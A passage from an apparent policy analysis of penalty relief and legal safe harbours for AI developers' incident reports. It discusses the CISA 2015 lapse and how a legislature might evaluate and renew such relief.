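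Even good figures would have been hard to interpret, because the lapse coincided with a shutdown that sent many federal employees home. Any fall in sharing could have been due to staff absences as well as the loss of legal protection. Some companies also behaved as if the Act still applied. SC Media's *Information sharing under CISA 2015 in limbo after government shuts down* reported that the security company Halcyon said it would continue sharing because it expected a renewal. The February 2026 law did renew the protections, retroactively to 30 September 2025, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

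We can therefore learn little from the episode about what would happen if companies believed the protection had ended permanently. It does suggest that companies used to sharing information won't necessarily stop because of a gap of a few weeks. AI developers don't have that habit yet, and sharing an account of their own failure is far riskier than sharing the address of a malicious server.

### Deciding whether to renew a 12-month relief

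The White House task force recommended 12 months of leniency, so anyone deciding whether to renew it will have less than a year of evidence. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false homicide tip. With similar delays, an evaluator reporting in the tenth month can expect reasonably complete data for only about the first seven.

The samples will also be small. Suppose random audits find 30 incidents in the year before relief, of which companies had reported 12, and 30 in the year after, of which they had reported 18. The capture rate appears to rise from 40% to 60%, but two samples of that size would differ by at least that much about one time in eight even if the relief had changed nothing. An evaluator should publish the figures but not treat them as conclusive.

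The content of the reports is better evidence at this scale. The authority can check whether each report contained something no outsider knew, whether the company fixed the cause, and whether anyone else used the information. Ten reports that each revealed a hidden failure would justify renewal better than 100 that repeated news coverage. The authority should also publish the relief's downsides, including the penalties it gave up and any company that repeated a violation after receiving leniency.

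An authority needs audits as well as reports to tell whether penalty relief is working, because reports don't cover the incidents that companies conceal. If audits keep finding serious incidents that companies knew about and concealed, the penalty discount may be too small or the chance of discovery too low. A legislature should be reluctant to renew the relief until it has paid for some audits.

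Companies' own testimony deserves less weight, because they benefit from leniency whether or not it changes what they report. Many may also not respond. When the Homeland Security inspector general asked 135 participants in the threat exchange for their views, only ten replied. Evaluators would learn more by asking a company which report it would not have filed without the relief, and what its lawyers advised at the time.

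An official justified the leniency by saying that agencies' enforcement standards might be out of date, and renewal should also depend on whether that reason still applies. If agencies rewrite the standards within the year, the relief has served its purpose and can end. If they haven't started, renewing it automatically would remove one of their reasons to do so.

The law should state in advance that reports filed before the safe harbour expires will stay protected. The 2015 Act does this for information that companies shared before it lapsed. Without such a clause, a company won't write a candid report, because a plaintiff could use it once the safe harbour ends. The evaluation should be due at least three months before the expiry date. If it is late, a single automatic extension of six months would prevent a gap in protection without letting the authority postpone the decision indefinitely.

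Penalty relief can reasonably have a short term with a firm end date, because a regulator can end a discount for future incidents with little harm to anyone who has already relied on it. Use protection needs to last longer, because a company deciding how frankly to describe a failure has to consider lawsuits that may start years later. A legislature would do better to make use protection permanent and require a published review every few years, so that opponents would have to win a vote to repeal it.
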